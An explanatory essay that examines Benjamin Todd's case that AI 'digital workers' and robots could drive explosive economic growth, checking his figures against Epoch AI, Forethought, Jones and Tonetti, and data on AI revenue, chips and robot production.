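# Benjamin Todd on the macroeconomics of AI automation

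## What has Todd written about the economics of AI, and what does it assume?

Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, and writes a Substack newsletter about advanced AI for general readers. In a handful of posts, he asks what happens to growth, wages and the income of people who own capital if machines can do people's jobs instead of only helping people do them. He uses other people's growth models rather than building his own, adds rough calculations, and explains what he thinks they imply.

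### The posts

Five posts carry most of the argument. Here they are in order, with the question Todd takes up in each.

- *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), 22 December 2024. What should one person do about savings, skills and citizenship if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches skilled people at most mental work) arrives within a couple of years?
- *How quickly could robots scale up?*, 12 January 2025. Once robots can do physical jobs, how soon could they make up a large part of the workforce?
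- *How not to lose your job to AI*, 24 June 2025. Which skills gain value while AI takes over the others?
- *AI is the most rapidly adopted technology in history*, 11 July 2025. How fast are people taking AI up?
- *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, early 2026. If AI becomes able to do whole jobs by itself, what happens next?

The 2026 essay matters most here because Todd brings his earlier pieces together in it. He had already discussed the three feedback loops that frame it, in algorithms, chips and robots, in *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, an interview the Future of Life Institute released in August 2025. A feedback loop here is a process whose results speed up the process itself, as when better AI helps design better AI. In spring 2026 he published two more posts, on how capable AI has become and whether its progress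 is speeding up, and in May a book of career advice.

### How he works

Todd describes the 2026 essay as a summary of research from the last five years. The footnotes in the version on 80,000 Hours' site, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, support that description. They repeatedly cite Epoch AI, a research group that works on AI and economics, and Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Todd's figure for growth under full automation comes from a paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, and his estimate of how far AI could accelerate its own improvement comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought. The essay is therefore not independent evidence for those numbers, and any error in Epoch's model would carry over to Todd's growth figure.

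Todd's own contribution is mostly Fermi estimates, which multiply a few rough quantities together to get an answer that can be trusted to about the nearest factor of ten. His post on robots is the clearest example. When he linked to it on the forum LessWrong, in *How quickly could robots scale up* (2025), he wrote "Nothing too new here", credited the researcher Carl Shulman with having made the case for years, and asked for corrections.

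One reader objected that Todd had left out the cost of servicing the robots. Todd replied that he hadn't expected maintenance to change the result much, and guessed that a car's upkeep costs under 10% of its price per year. Another reader pointed out that a car running twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, and put the upkeep closer to 220%. The post now allows a third of the purchase price per year for maintenance, which is still well below that reader's figure but doubles the hardware cost over the robot's assumed three-year life. Todd concluded that a robot would cost ten to a hundred times less per hour than a worker in a rich country, and doubling one component doesn't overturn such a loose claim. A missing factor of two does little harm to a Fermi estimate, but it's also possible to leave out an input without which production would stop altogether, and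 nothing in the estimate would show it. Todd asked his readers to help him find any such inputs.

Todd sometimes discounts estimates that would support his case. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written around May 2026, Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, partly because software engineers in an earlier experiment had greatly overestimated their gains from AI. He reckoned that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because AI research needs computing power as well as labour.

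### What he takes for granted

The central term in the 2026 essay is "digital worker", which means an AI that completes open-ended jobs by itself, such as building a company or overseeing scientific experiments. An AI that does a salesperson's whole job is a digital worker, while a chatbot that only drafts the salesperson's emails is a tool. Todd assumes that AI capabilities will keep improving and works out the consequences. He says he doesn't try to assess whether or when digital workers will exist.

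The essay's conclusions therefore depend on its assumption about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks AI will never run a company could accept every economic step in the essay and still expect ordinary growth for the next thirty years. Todd thinks most arguments against explosive growth dispute this assumption rather than the economics.

Todd's scenario also requires more than clever software. He grants that without capable robots the process would fizzle out once extra disembodied thinking stopped being useful, and that governments might bar robots from so many tasks that the industrial part never starts. The robots also have to be cheap, or nobody would build millions of them.

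Elsewhere, in the spring 2026 post *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd put the chance that AI can automate AI research before 2029 at about 25%. In an interview that Qureshi (2026) recorded for the charity's podcast on 7 May, he laid out three scenarios: an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, one in the early 2030s, or a plateau that could last several decades. In the plateau scenario, the essay's premise could stay false for most of a reader's career.

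### How close the agents are

In June 2025 Todd wrote that even in software engineering, its strongest field, AI could do only tasks of about an hour, whereas most jobs there consist of projects that last for days and require working with a team. The research organisation METR tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Todd reported that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%. For Mythos he guessed about 40 hours and 6 hours respectively, by extrapolating from other tests. How far agents have come since 2025 therefore depends a good deal on how often they need to be right. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

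A digital worker has to handle more than well-specified software tasks. In the spring, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost everyone: managing any project longer than a couple of days (his example is getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom), dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He also named six thresholds that he thinks matter more than the word "AGI": the automation of coding, of AI research, of most remote work, of scientific research, of AI's own means of production (chips, solar panels and software), and finally of most economically important tasks, including physical ones. AI had crossed none of them at that point, though he thought it might automate coding fairly soon.

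Todd isn't reassured by how little of most jobs AI does now. In his May interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the length of tasks AI can do may be growing as much as eightfold per year, and asked listeners to imagine the same rate applied to a job. An AI that does 0.5% of the job this year, a few minutes a week, does 4% the next year, 32% the year after, and practically all of it in the fourth year. The arithmetic is right, and the example is a useful warning against predicting the future from today's employment figures. But it assumes that the share of a job an AI can do grows as fast as the length of its tasks, which nobody has shown. If the last third of a job is messier than the rest, progress could be very quick up to 60 or 70% and then very slow.

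Todd's July 2025 post, subtitled "7 charts about AI deployment", is about how fast people are taking up AI, not how fast it is replacing workers. Its title makes a slightly stronger claim than Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which found that same month that people are adopting AI faster than *most* technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Five months later, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that growth was still roughly on trend. Evidence from late 2026 is more mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated on 18 November 2026, reports that only about a quarter of users say they use AI daily. Executives surveyed in seven countries expect a net 4% of firms to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

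Todd thinks digital workers would spread much faster than earlier technologies because they could fill existing jobs without firms having to reorganise around them. Adoption figures for chatbots can't test this, because people who consult a chatbot twice a week are using a tool, however many of them there are.

### The economics the argument needs

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives output from the inputs used. The standard one is

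Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, everything the economy produces in a year. K is capital, such as factories, machines and chips. L is labour, the number of workers. A is technology, or how much the economy gets out of given amounts of capital and labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1, and one third is a common value. Raising capital by 1% raises output by roughly a%.

If the economy doubles its capital but keeps the same workers, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 26%. Doubling capital again adds another 26%. Doubling output with capital alone takes eight times the capital, since 8^(1/3) = 2. The gains are limited because the same people have to run all the machines.

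If the number of workers doubles as well, output also doubles, since 2^(1/3) × 2^(2/3) = 2. This is constant returns to scale. The intuition is that a second identical factory with an identical crew would produce the same output again. Todd relies on this idea heavily. In a footnote on 80,000 Hours, he adds that the evidence, if anything, favours increasing returns, because larger economies innovate more and produce more cheaply.

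The *marginal product of labour* is the extra output from one more worker. If a tenth baker raises a bakery's daily output from £2,000 to £2,150, the marginal product is £150, and in a competitive market that sets the baker's wage. In the formula, the marginal product equals (1−a)Y/L. Multiplying that wage by the number of workers gives a total wage bill of (1−a)Y. The fraction of output paid in wages, 1−a, is the *labour share*, which is two-thirds when a is one third. A café that earns £300,000 after paying for its ingredients, and pays £200,000 of it in wages, has a labour share of two-thirds.

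A machine is a *substitute* for labour if it can do the worker's job and a *complement* if it makes the worker more productive. The same machine can be both. For example, a cash machine replaces a bank teller's counting of notes and frees the teller to talk to customers about mortgages. In the formula above, capital as a whole is a complement to labour. When K doubles and L stays the same, output per worker rises by 26%, and the wage rises with it.

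A *bottleneck* is a task or input that stays scarce and limits output however cheap everything else becomes. Todd's example is the radiologist, who by his account spends only about a third of the working day analysing images. If AI makes that part two or three times faster, the radiologist can see 20 to 29% more patients (Todd says 20 or 30%). Even if AI makes it instantaneous, the gain is only 50%, because talking to patients and colleagues takes as long as before. In SuperDataScience's podcast interview *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (July 2026), Todd therefore recommends continually moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear.

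The production function has no such ceiling, because enough capital can always make up for a shortage of labour, even if the amount required becomes absurd. The view that a few tasks that are hard to automate will hold back the whole economy requires a different function, and much of the dispute between Todd and more cautious economists is over which function fits.

In the equation, an AI tool belongs in K or A, and either way it raises the wages of the people who use it. A digital worker belongs in L with human workers, but it can be manufactured. Todd objects that most economic modelling of AI implicitly treats it as a tool. If economists model it as a digital worker instead, he writes, "it's pretty hard not to get explosive growth".

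## Why does Todd expect AI workers to make growth explosive?

Todd expects AI workers to make growth explosive because they would let an economy turn its output into more workers, which it can't do quickly with people. A country can save part of its income and build factories, but it will have roughly the same number of workers next year, so each new factory adds less than the one before. If firms could buy a robot that does a person's whole job, they could expand the workforce just as they add factories. With constant returns to scale, output would then grow in proportion to the robots and factories, and the economy could keep reinvesting part of it in both.

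Todd argues that simply adding AI workers would make growth much faster, but still exponential, as it is today. For the growth rate to rise year after year, the AI workers would also have to improve technology.

### A model with robots in it

Take the production function Y = A K^a L^(1−a) and suppose that robots do all the work, so that L is now the number of robots. Each robot costs p. Total capital, W, is the factories plus the robots, or K + pL. Firms get the most output from a given W if they spend the fraction a of it on factories and 1−a on robots. Putting that split into the formula gives

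Y = B W, where B = A a^a (1−a)^(1−a) / p^(1−a)

B is output per unit of total capital, and it stays the same however large W becomes. In the ordinary economy it falls, because eight times the capital produces only twice the output. If people save a share s of output and capital wears out at a rate d each year, the economy grows at

g = sB − d

Growth depends heavily on the price of a robot, p. When a is one third, a tenfold fall in p multiplies B by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Suppose that £100 of capital produces £25 of output a year, people save a quarter of their income, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 1.25% a year. If robots become ten times cheaper, the same £100 produces £116 a year, and growth rises to 24%.

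Depreciation can undo much of this growth. If robots last three years, as Todd assumes in his cost estimate, about a third of them need replacing every year. Robots make up two-thirds of the capital in this example, so overall depreciation rises from 5% to about 24%, and growth drops from 24% to 5%. Halving the price of robots again brings growth back to 22%. Whether robots cause explosive growth therefore depends on how cheap they are and how long they last.

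### Where the 30% comes from

Todd writes that Epoch has shown what happens if a general-purpose robot costs under $10,000: in a standard growth model, output grows by 30% a year. His footnote leads to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides. An appendix contains the model above, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour, fitted to the American economy of 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap an AI that replaces one worker must be for growth to exceed 30%, and find

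cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20%, the threshold is about $15,000. Todd's figure of $10,000 is more cautious and would be enough with a saving rate of 15%.

However, the two figures don't cover the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu count only computing and electricity, and expressly leave out the robot's body. They take an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, and price that much computing at about $15,000. They mention that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000. With $100,000 per worker and a saving rate of 20%, their formula gives growth of about 8% before depreciation. The formula applies equally to chips and metal, so Todd's sentence is correct if $10,000 buys the whole worker, body included, but the paper doesn't show that it could.

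Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as negligible. They acknowledge that if capital wore out at 30% a year, the saving rate would have to double to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. At that rate of depreciation and with 20% saving, the economy wouldn't grow at all at the $15,000 threshold. If only the chips wear out that fast and other capital lasts much longer, growth comes to about 7%.

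Cheaper computing would help, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price that halves roughly every two and a half years. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is at the high end, ten times the central one, they think explosive growth looks unlikely at the computing prices of the time.

Erdil and Besiroglu also take seriously the objection that consumption may not keep up with a growing robot workforce. Output can double when the human population doubles because there are twice as many consumers, but if only the robot population doubles, each person must consume twice as much, which may be harder without new kinds of goods. They answer that lifting everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times and require no new technology. They still expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI doesn't speed up research.

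### If the workers also do research

Suppose AI workers, factories and research effort all double. Output doubles even if technology doesn't improve. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States in which technology rises by about 0.32% for each 1% increase in research effort, so doubling research eventually improves technology by a quarter. Output then grows to 2.5 times its original level instead of twice, and the economy has proportionally more to reinvest. Each doubling takes less time than the one before. Mathematically, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which in practice means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

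This result holds even without exactly constant returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates whenever the research figure (0.32) and the returns to scale on all the inputs that investment can expand add up to more than one. Growth would therefore still accelerate if doubling those inputs raised output by only about 60%. Returns would fall below that level only if land or energy became a serious constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy. A hundredfold expansion is enough for 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

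In an earlier review, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, Trammell and Korinek find that growth models give anything from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time. The outcome depends on how well capital can substitute for labour, how many tasks it takes over, and whether it also makes research more productive.

Todd thinks history supports the accelerating version. By his figures, there was almost no growth before agriculture, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and more than 1% after the Industrial Revolution. For most of that time, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Then, in the last hundred years or so, population stopped keeping pace with the economy, and growth levelled off. With AI workers, an economy could again turn output into a larger workforce, and much faster than people can raise children.

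The theory behind this explains why growth accelerated for so long, why the acceleration ended when birth rates fell, and why no economy has sustained growth far faster than human populations can grow. But the data for the distant past are poor, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that economists dispute how well the theory fits them. Some economists think that institutions, such as secure property rights, explain more than population size does. If they're right, billions of extra workers wouldn't by themselves repeat the acceleration. The simpler argument from reinvestment doesn't depend on this history, so Todd's case for fast growth could hold even if his case for accelerating growth failed.

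### GATE

The argument so far assumes that robots replace all workers at once. Epoch built the GATE simulation to try to trace how today's economy could reach that point. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes the simulation's three linked parts in full.

- Investment buys AI chips and pays for research into better chips and better algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of computing available after adjusting for improvements in software.
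- Effective compute goes partly into training AI, which widens the range of tasks it can do, and partly into running it, which supplies more digital workers for each of those tasks.
- Human and digital workers combine with ordinary capital to produce output, and part of the output goes back into investment.

A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to give a typical household the best possible lifetime consumption. In the default settings, this planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Full automation takes about 10^36.5 operations of effective training compute, roughly eleven orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start. The range of automated tasks begins to widen about halfway there, while ordinary technology never improves.

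In the default run that Todd quotes, world GDP doubles within five years, by which point it is growing 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times its starting size and growing 50% a year, and there are 500 billion AI workers, well over a hundred for every human worker.

Todd describes the run as starting when an AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the simulation begins in 2025, and the 10% is the starting value that makes spending on computing in the model match actual spending. The simulation's early years can therefore be compared with what has happened, and they match poorly. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when a $500 billion project counted as enormous. They call the default figure of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

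The planner spends so much because wages worldwide total about $50 trillion a year, and getting AI to do that work a little sooner is worth almost any price to someone who is sure it's possible. Real investors aren't sure, and they don't expect to keep all the gains.

GATE also contains no robots. AI in the model can do physical tasks without any additional equipment, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025). Todd presents GATE as an example of a slower takeoff driven by chips and robotic workers, but the simulation can support only the part about chips. Epoch also leaves out any help that AI might give to research outside computing, but this omission makes the results too low if Todd is right about innovation.

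Epoch advises people to use GATE for qualitative insight and not to treat its numbers as forecasts. According to the documentation, the model probably predicts poorly close to full automation and afterwards, so the fifteen-year figures are even less reliable than the five-year ones. Todd can still draw on GATE's qualitative account, in which automation raises output, output pays for more computing, and growth takes off well before machines can do everything. Many economists reject the claim that growth would take off that early.

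### Weak links

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks, or weak links. If most of the economy works like the radiologist's job, making some tasks free adds surprisingly little to growth.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, makes this case in "AI and Our Economic Future" (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026). As the blog Conversable Economist summarises, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations,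 AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

Todd answers the historical part of the objection by saying that earlier inventions, such as electric light, couldn't replace workers in general. Once everyone has electric light, people don't keep buying more of it in a self-sustaining loop. This is a good reply if AI becomes a full substitute for labour, but it doesn't address the years in which AI can do half the work.

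Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much weak links matter. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023 (the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain).

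Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future twice, with AI automating research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in that case, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. The paper is preliminary, and part of its data comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

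GATE also includes weak links. Its substitution parameter, −0.65 by default, sets how much a shortage of one task holds back the rest, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho expected these bottlenecks to slow growth more than they did. In the default run, growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, although reaching 30% growth requires AI to do 50 to 70%. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways at once: investors doubt that full automation is possible, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

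Much of the disagreement between the two models with weak links comes from the pace of automation in each. With GATE's substitution parameter, suppose that labour becomes unlimited on 30% of tasks and everyone moves to the other 70%. Effective labour rises to about two and a half times its original level, and so does output once capital has caught up. That is growth of 20% a year if it takes five years, but less than 2% a year if it takes fifty. The same bottlenecks therefore allow either a boom or ordinary growth, depending on how quickly AI learns the tasks and firms hand them over. Jones and Tonetti base their pace on seventy years of American data, while Epoch derives its pace from a planner who spends a quarter of world output on AI. GATE's timing is a guide only if Todd is right that digital workers would spread unusually fast.

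The strength of the bottlenecks is also in dispute. In GATE's formula, unlimited labour on half of all tasks would double GDP even if no displaced workers moved to other tasks and nobody built new capital. The gain would be as small as Jones's 19% only if tasks depended on each other much more strongly, or if the AI were only modestly better than the people it replaced.

Epoch takes its value of −0.65 from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this isn't the same as how easily one task substitutes for another, because firms can also change which tasks they automate. If the studies' estimates include some of that switching, the true bottlenecks are tighter than those in GATE. Potlogea and Ho reply that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

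Some support for fast growth under partial automation comes from outside Epoch. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios illustrate what different rates of AI progress would imply, so they don't show which rate is likely.

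### Do the sceptics only deny the premise?

Jones and Tonetti partly support Todd's claim that most sceptics dispute his assumption about AI rather than the economics. In their model, growth becomes explosive once machines can do every task, and they cite several papers, including one by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, that describe how this could happen if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. They don't dispute the logic of these papers, but object that they describe theoretical possibilities, and try to estimate how long the last tasks will take to automate.

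But someone could agree that AI will do most jobs by 2040 and still make that estimate of slow growth, because they think the remaining jobs will limit output. Todd's argument from full substitution doesn't address this economic claim.

Even when the substitutes exist, governments may forbid their use, and people may want a human teacher or therapist however good the machine is. Erdil and Besiroglu consider both objections and think neither is likely to prevent explosive growth. They calculate that even if a quarter of all tasks required humans and the bottlenecks were severe, output would rise about eightfold, although the rise might be too slow for growth ever to look explosive.

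The most direct challenge comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Across many simulations, annual growth was higher in the second world by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. An extra 2.6 points would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it wouldn't raise ordinary growth to 30%. So a growth model can include full substitutes for workers and still produce growth well short of explosive.

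Todd also words his claim more strongly than the paper behind his 30% figure does. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unreasonable to put the chance of explosive growth below 20% if AI can do most or all tasks. On that condition, they estimate that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as between 33% and 66%.

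## How fast could the AI and robot workforce grow?

In Todd's account, better algorithms let the same chips run more digital workers, revenue from those workers pays for more chips, and factories build robots for the physical jobs. He estimates that an explosion led by algorithms would take three to twelve months, while one led by chips and robots would take five to twenty years.

### Algorithms

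To judge whether AI could speed up its own improvement, Todd proposes asking whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, doubling the number of digital researchers produces improvements that let the same chips run twice as many researchers again, and the process sustains itself.

A simple model shows why doubling is the threshold. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose algorithm quality is proportional to R^r. Doubling R then multiplies quality by 2^r. If AIs do all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to quality, because better algorithms mean more researchers. If r is 1.2, each doubling of quality takes 11% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so progress slows.

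Todd says estimates from past research suggest a good chance that the true value is above one, though it could be below. The small model also overstates the strength of the loop, because it leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips and time to test their ideas, so Todd thinks an overnight explosion is implausible.

Todd relies on Tom Davidson of Forethought for an estimate of how far the loop would go before returns diminish. Davidson's best guess is that three years of AI progress would fit into one, though he thinks ten years' worth is possible. Efficiency has been tripling annually, so Todd calculates that three years of progress would multiply the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run by 27. Ten million digital workers would become about 270 million within a year, and they would also be smarter. Ten years of progress at the same rate would give 590 billion, so the result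 depends enormously on how far the loop goes.

The tripling comes from an Epoch survey of *training* efficiency, or how much less computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. The number of workers depends on the cost of *running* the model. Todd acknowledges the difference in a footnote and says that many experts expect the two to move together. Running costs have fallen faster, though some of that may reflect thinner profit margins. But future models may be larger, so the same chips would run fewer of them.

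Todd's starting figure of ten million now looks modest. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. That is the whole industry's supply, and few of those agents could do a researcher's job unaided. But if AI learns to do AI research, there will be enough hardware to run millions of copies from the first day.

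According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about once a month. Todd's test depends on how much faster algorithms improve as a result, which is much harder to measure.

### Chips

The chip loop works even if algorithms don't improve. Todd supposes that a chip costs $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a professional who brings in $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner would want as many chips as possible. Roughly half of AI chips serve customers and half train new models, so doubling the number of chips lets a company run twice as many AI workers and train better ones. If revenue more than doubles as a result, the company can buy still more chips.

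Todd thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the algorithmic one, because this loop seems to be running already. He writes that chip production doubles about every year, while the leading AI companies' computing power grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

The figures for chips have held up well. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Todd's yearly doubling, from 270 million AI workers to 540 million, is therefore cautious. Spending on computing has also grown within his range, about fourfold a year at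 Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Companies report a "run rate", which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, well ahead of Todd's pace. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) and Anthropic's rose 45% to $16.8 billion (Wheatley 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At these rates, revenue would grow four- or fivefold in a year.

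OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter.

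The chip loop depends on the whole industry's revenue, and some of OpenAI's missing growth probably went to competitors. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion, though the company's filing warned that growth may slow. The two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion in November, 4.4 times their January total and still within Todd's range. This sum is rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth has slowed since August to a pace of about 2.4 times a year, but it would take another two quarters like that to refute Todd's trend.

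A plateau could do more damage than Todd's description of the loop suggests, because revenue doesn't yet pay for the chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the generative AI market's annual revenue. Comparing the two figures overstates the gap a little, since some of the chips do other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram, and all of them last for several years. Still, much of the money comes from investors and from the cloud companies' other businesses, and this funding depends on what they expect AI to earn. OpenAI is reportedly having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

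Todd also overstates how much computing power each round of investment buys. He says that doubling investment in chips has produced about five times as much computing power, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. But his footnote makes clear that this work is about doubling *research effort* on semiconductors. A company that doubles its order for chips gets twice as many chips. Computing power per dollar also improves by about 30% a year, but that is far less than a fivefold gain. Todd's footnotes mention electricity as another limit. AI data centres use about 1% of the electricity supply today, and seven more doublings would take them past the entire present supply.

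### The price of a robot

In January 2025, Todd estimated that humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each and that manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar energy got 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and he assumes the same for robots. Ten doublings would raise output about a thousandfold and cut the price to 0.8^10, or 11%, of what it was. The new price would be a little over $10,000, about what it costs to manufacture a car. Since a humanoid contains a tenth of a car's materials, Todd thinks the price could eventually fall to $1,000, which he doubles to $2,000 in case precise hands stay difficult to make.

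A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour in hardware. Todd allows about the same amount for maintenance, and electricity adds 3 cents, so the total is roughly $0.80 an hour. At first the AI that controls the robot would cost far more than the robot, perhaps $10 an hour. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, the AI's cost would fall below two cents an hour in six years.

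The result is sensitive to the 20% figure. Todd mentions estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries. At 5%, the robot still costs $60,000 after ten doublings and about $4.60 an hour to run. At 40%, it costs $600. Even the $60,000 robot would undercut most workers in rich countries, so demand would be strong in either case. But Todd's claim of 30% economic growth depends on a robot that costs under $10,000, and this one costs six times that much.

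Robots also become cheap late in this calculation, because ten doublings from 10,000 means producing ten million a year. Somebody has to buy the early ones at close to full price. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, suggests that buyers would do so if the robots were good enough. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, as well as the best workers, could do six times as much work and pay back its $100,000 cost in five months.

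Today's robots are nowhere near that good. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch, Denain and Rivière (2026) report that most humanoids can't do much useful work and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output has been doubling every six months. Forethought put the price of a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025, so Todd's $100,000 was already towards the high end. Four-legged robots have become much cheaper. Chinese makers undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and a basic model now costs about $1,600. These robots are simpler than humanoids, but their fall in price makes Todd's price curve easier to believe.

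### A billion robots a year

Todd estimates how many robots the world could make from the weight of the cars it already produces. Manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If converted factories could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take under five years, and points to the American car companies that switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. In the 2026 essay he widens the estimate to a range of 100 million to a billion.

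He expects scaling up robot production to take much longer without the car factories. Growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires nearly 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years even if output doubled annually, as Tesla's did in many years.

For output to grow a hundred-thousandfold in five years, it would have to grow tenfold every year. American wartime production grew much more slowly than that, even at the height of mobilisation. Denain and Rivière's figures show annual growth of 2.8-fold for fighter planes, 4.5-fold for tanks and 4.7-fold for synthetic rubber. Even at the rate for rubber, the same increase would take seven and a half years. When one reader of the post suggested that robots might manage tenfold growth, Todd acknowledged that wartime industry hadn't quite achieved it.

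Weight may also be the wrong measure. Another reader pointed out that a robot has far more motors and joints than a car, and Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for the extra difficulty. The right factor could be closer to ten, because Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory will produce about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, while car factories produce about 0.1 cars. At that density, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, just below the bottom of Todd's later range. Their robot estimate is also rough, since it comes from one company's discounted production target, but it is based on a factory that makes robots.

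A commenter on Todd's Substack argued that parts are a bigger problem than factory space, which is rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant depends on whole regions of suppliers. The commenter thought that robots are less like cars than like surgical robots or chip-making equipment, which people still build by hand, and that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

Epoch's study supports part of this. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong joint movement. If robot makers used the world's entire supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would need six billion of one type, planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million. Robots with dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers.

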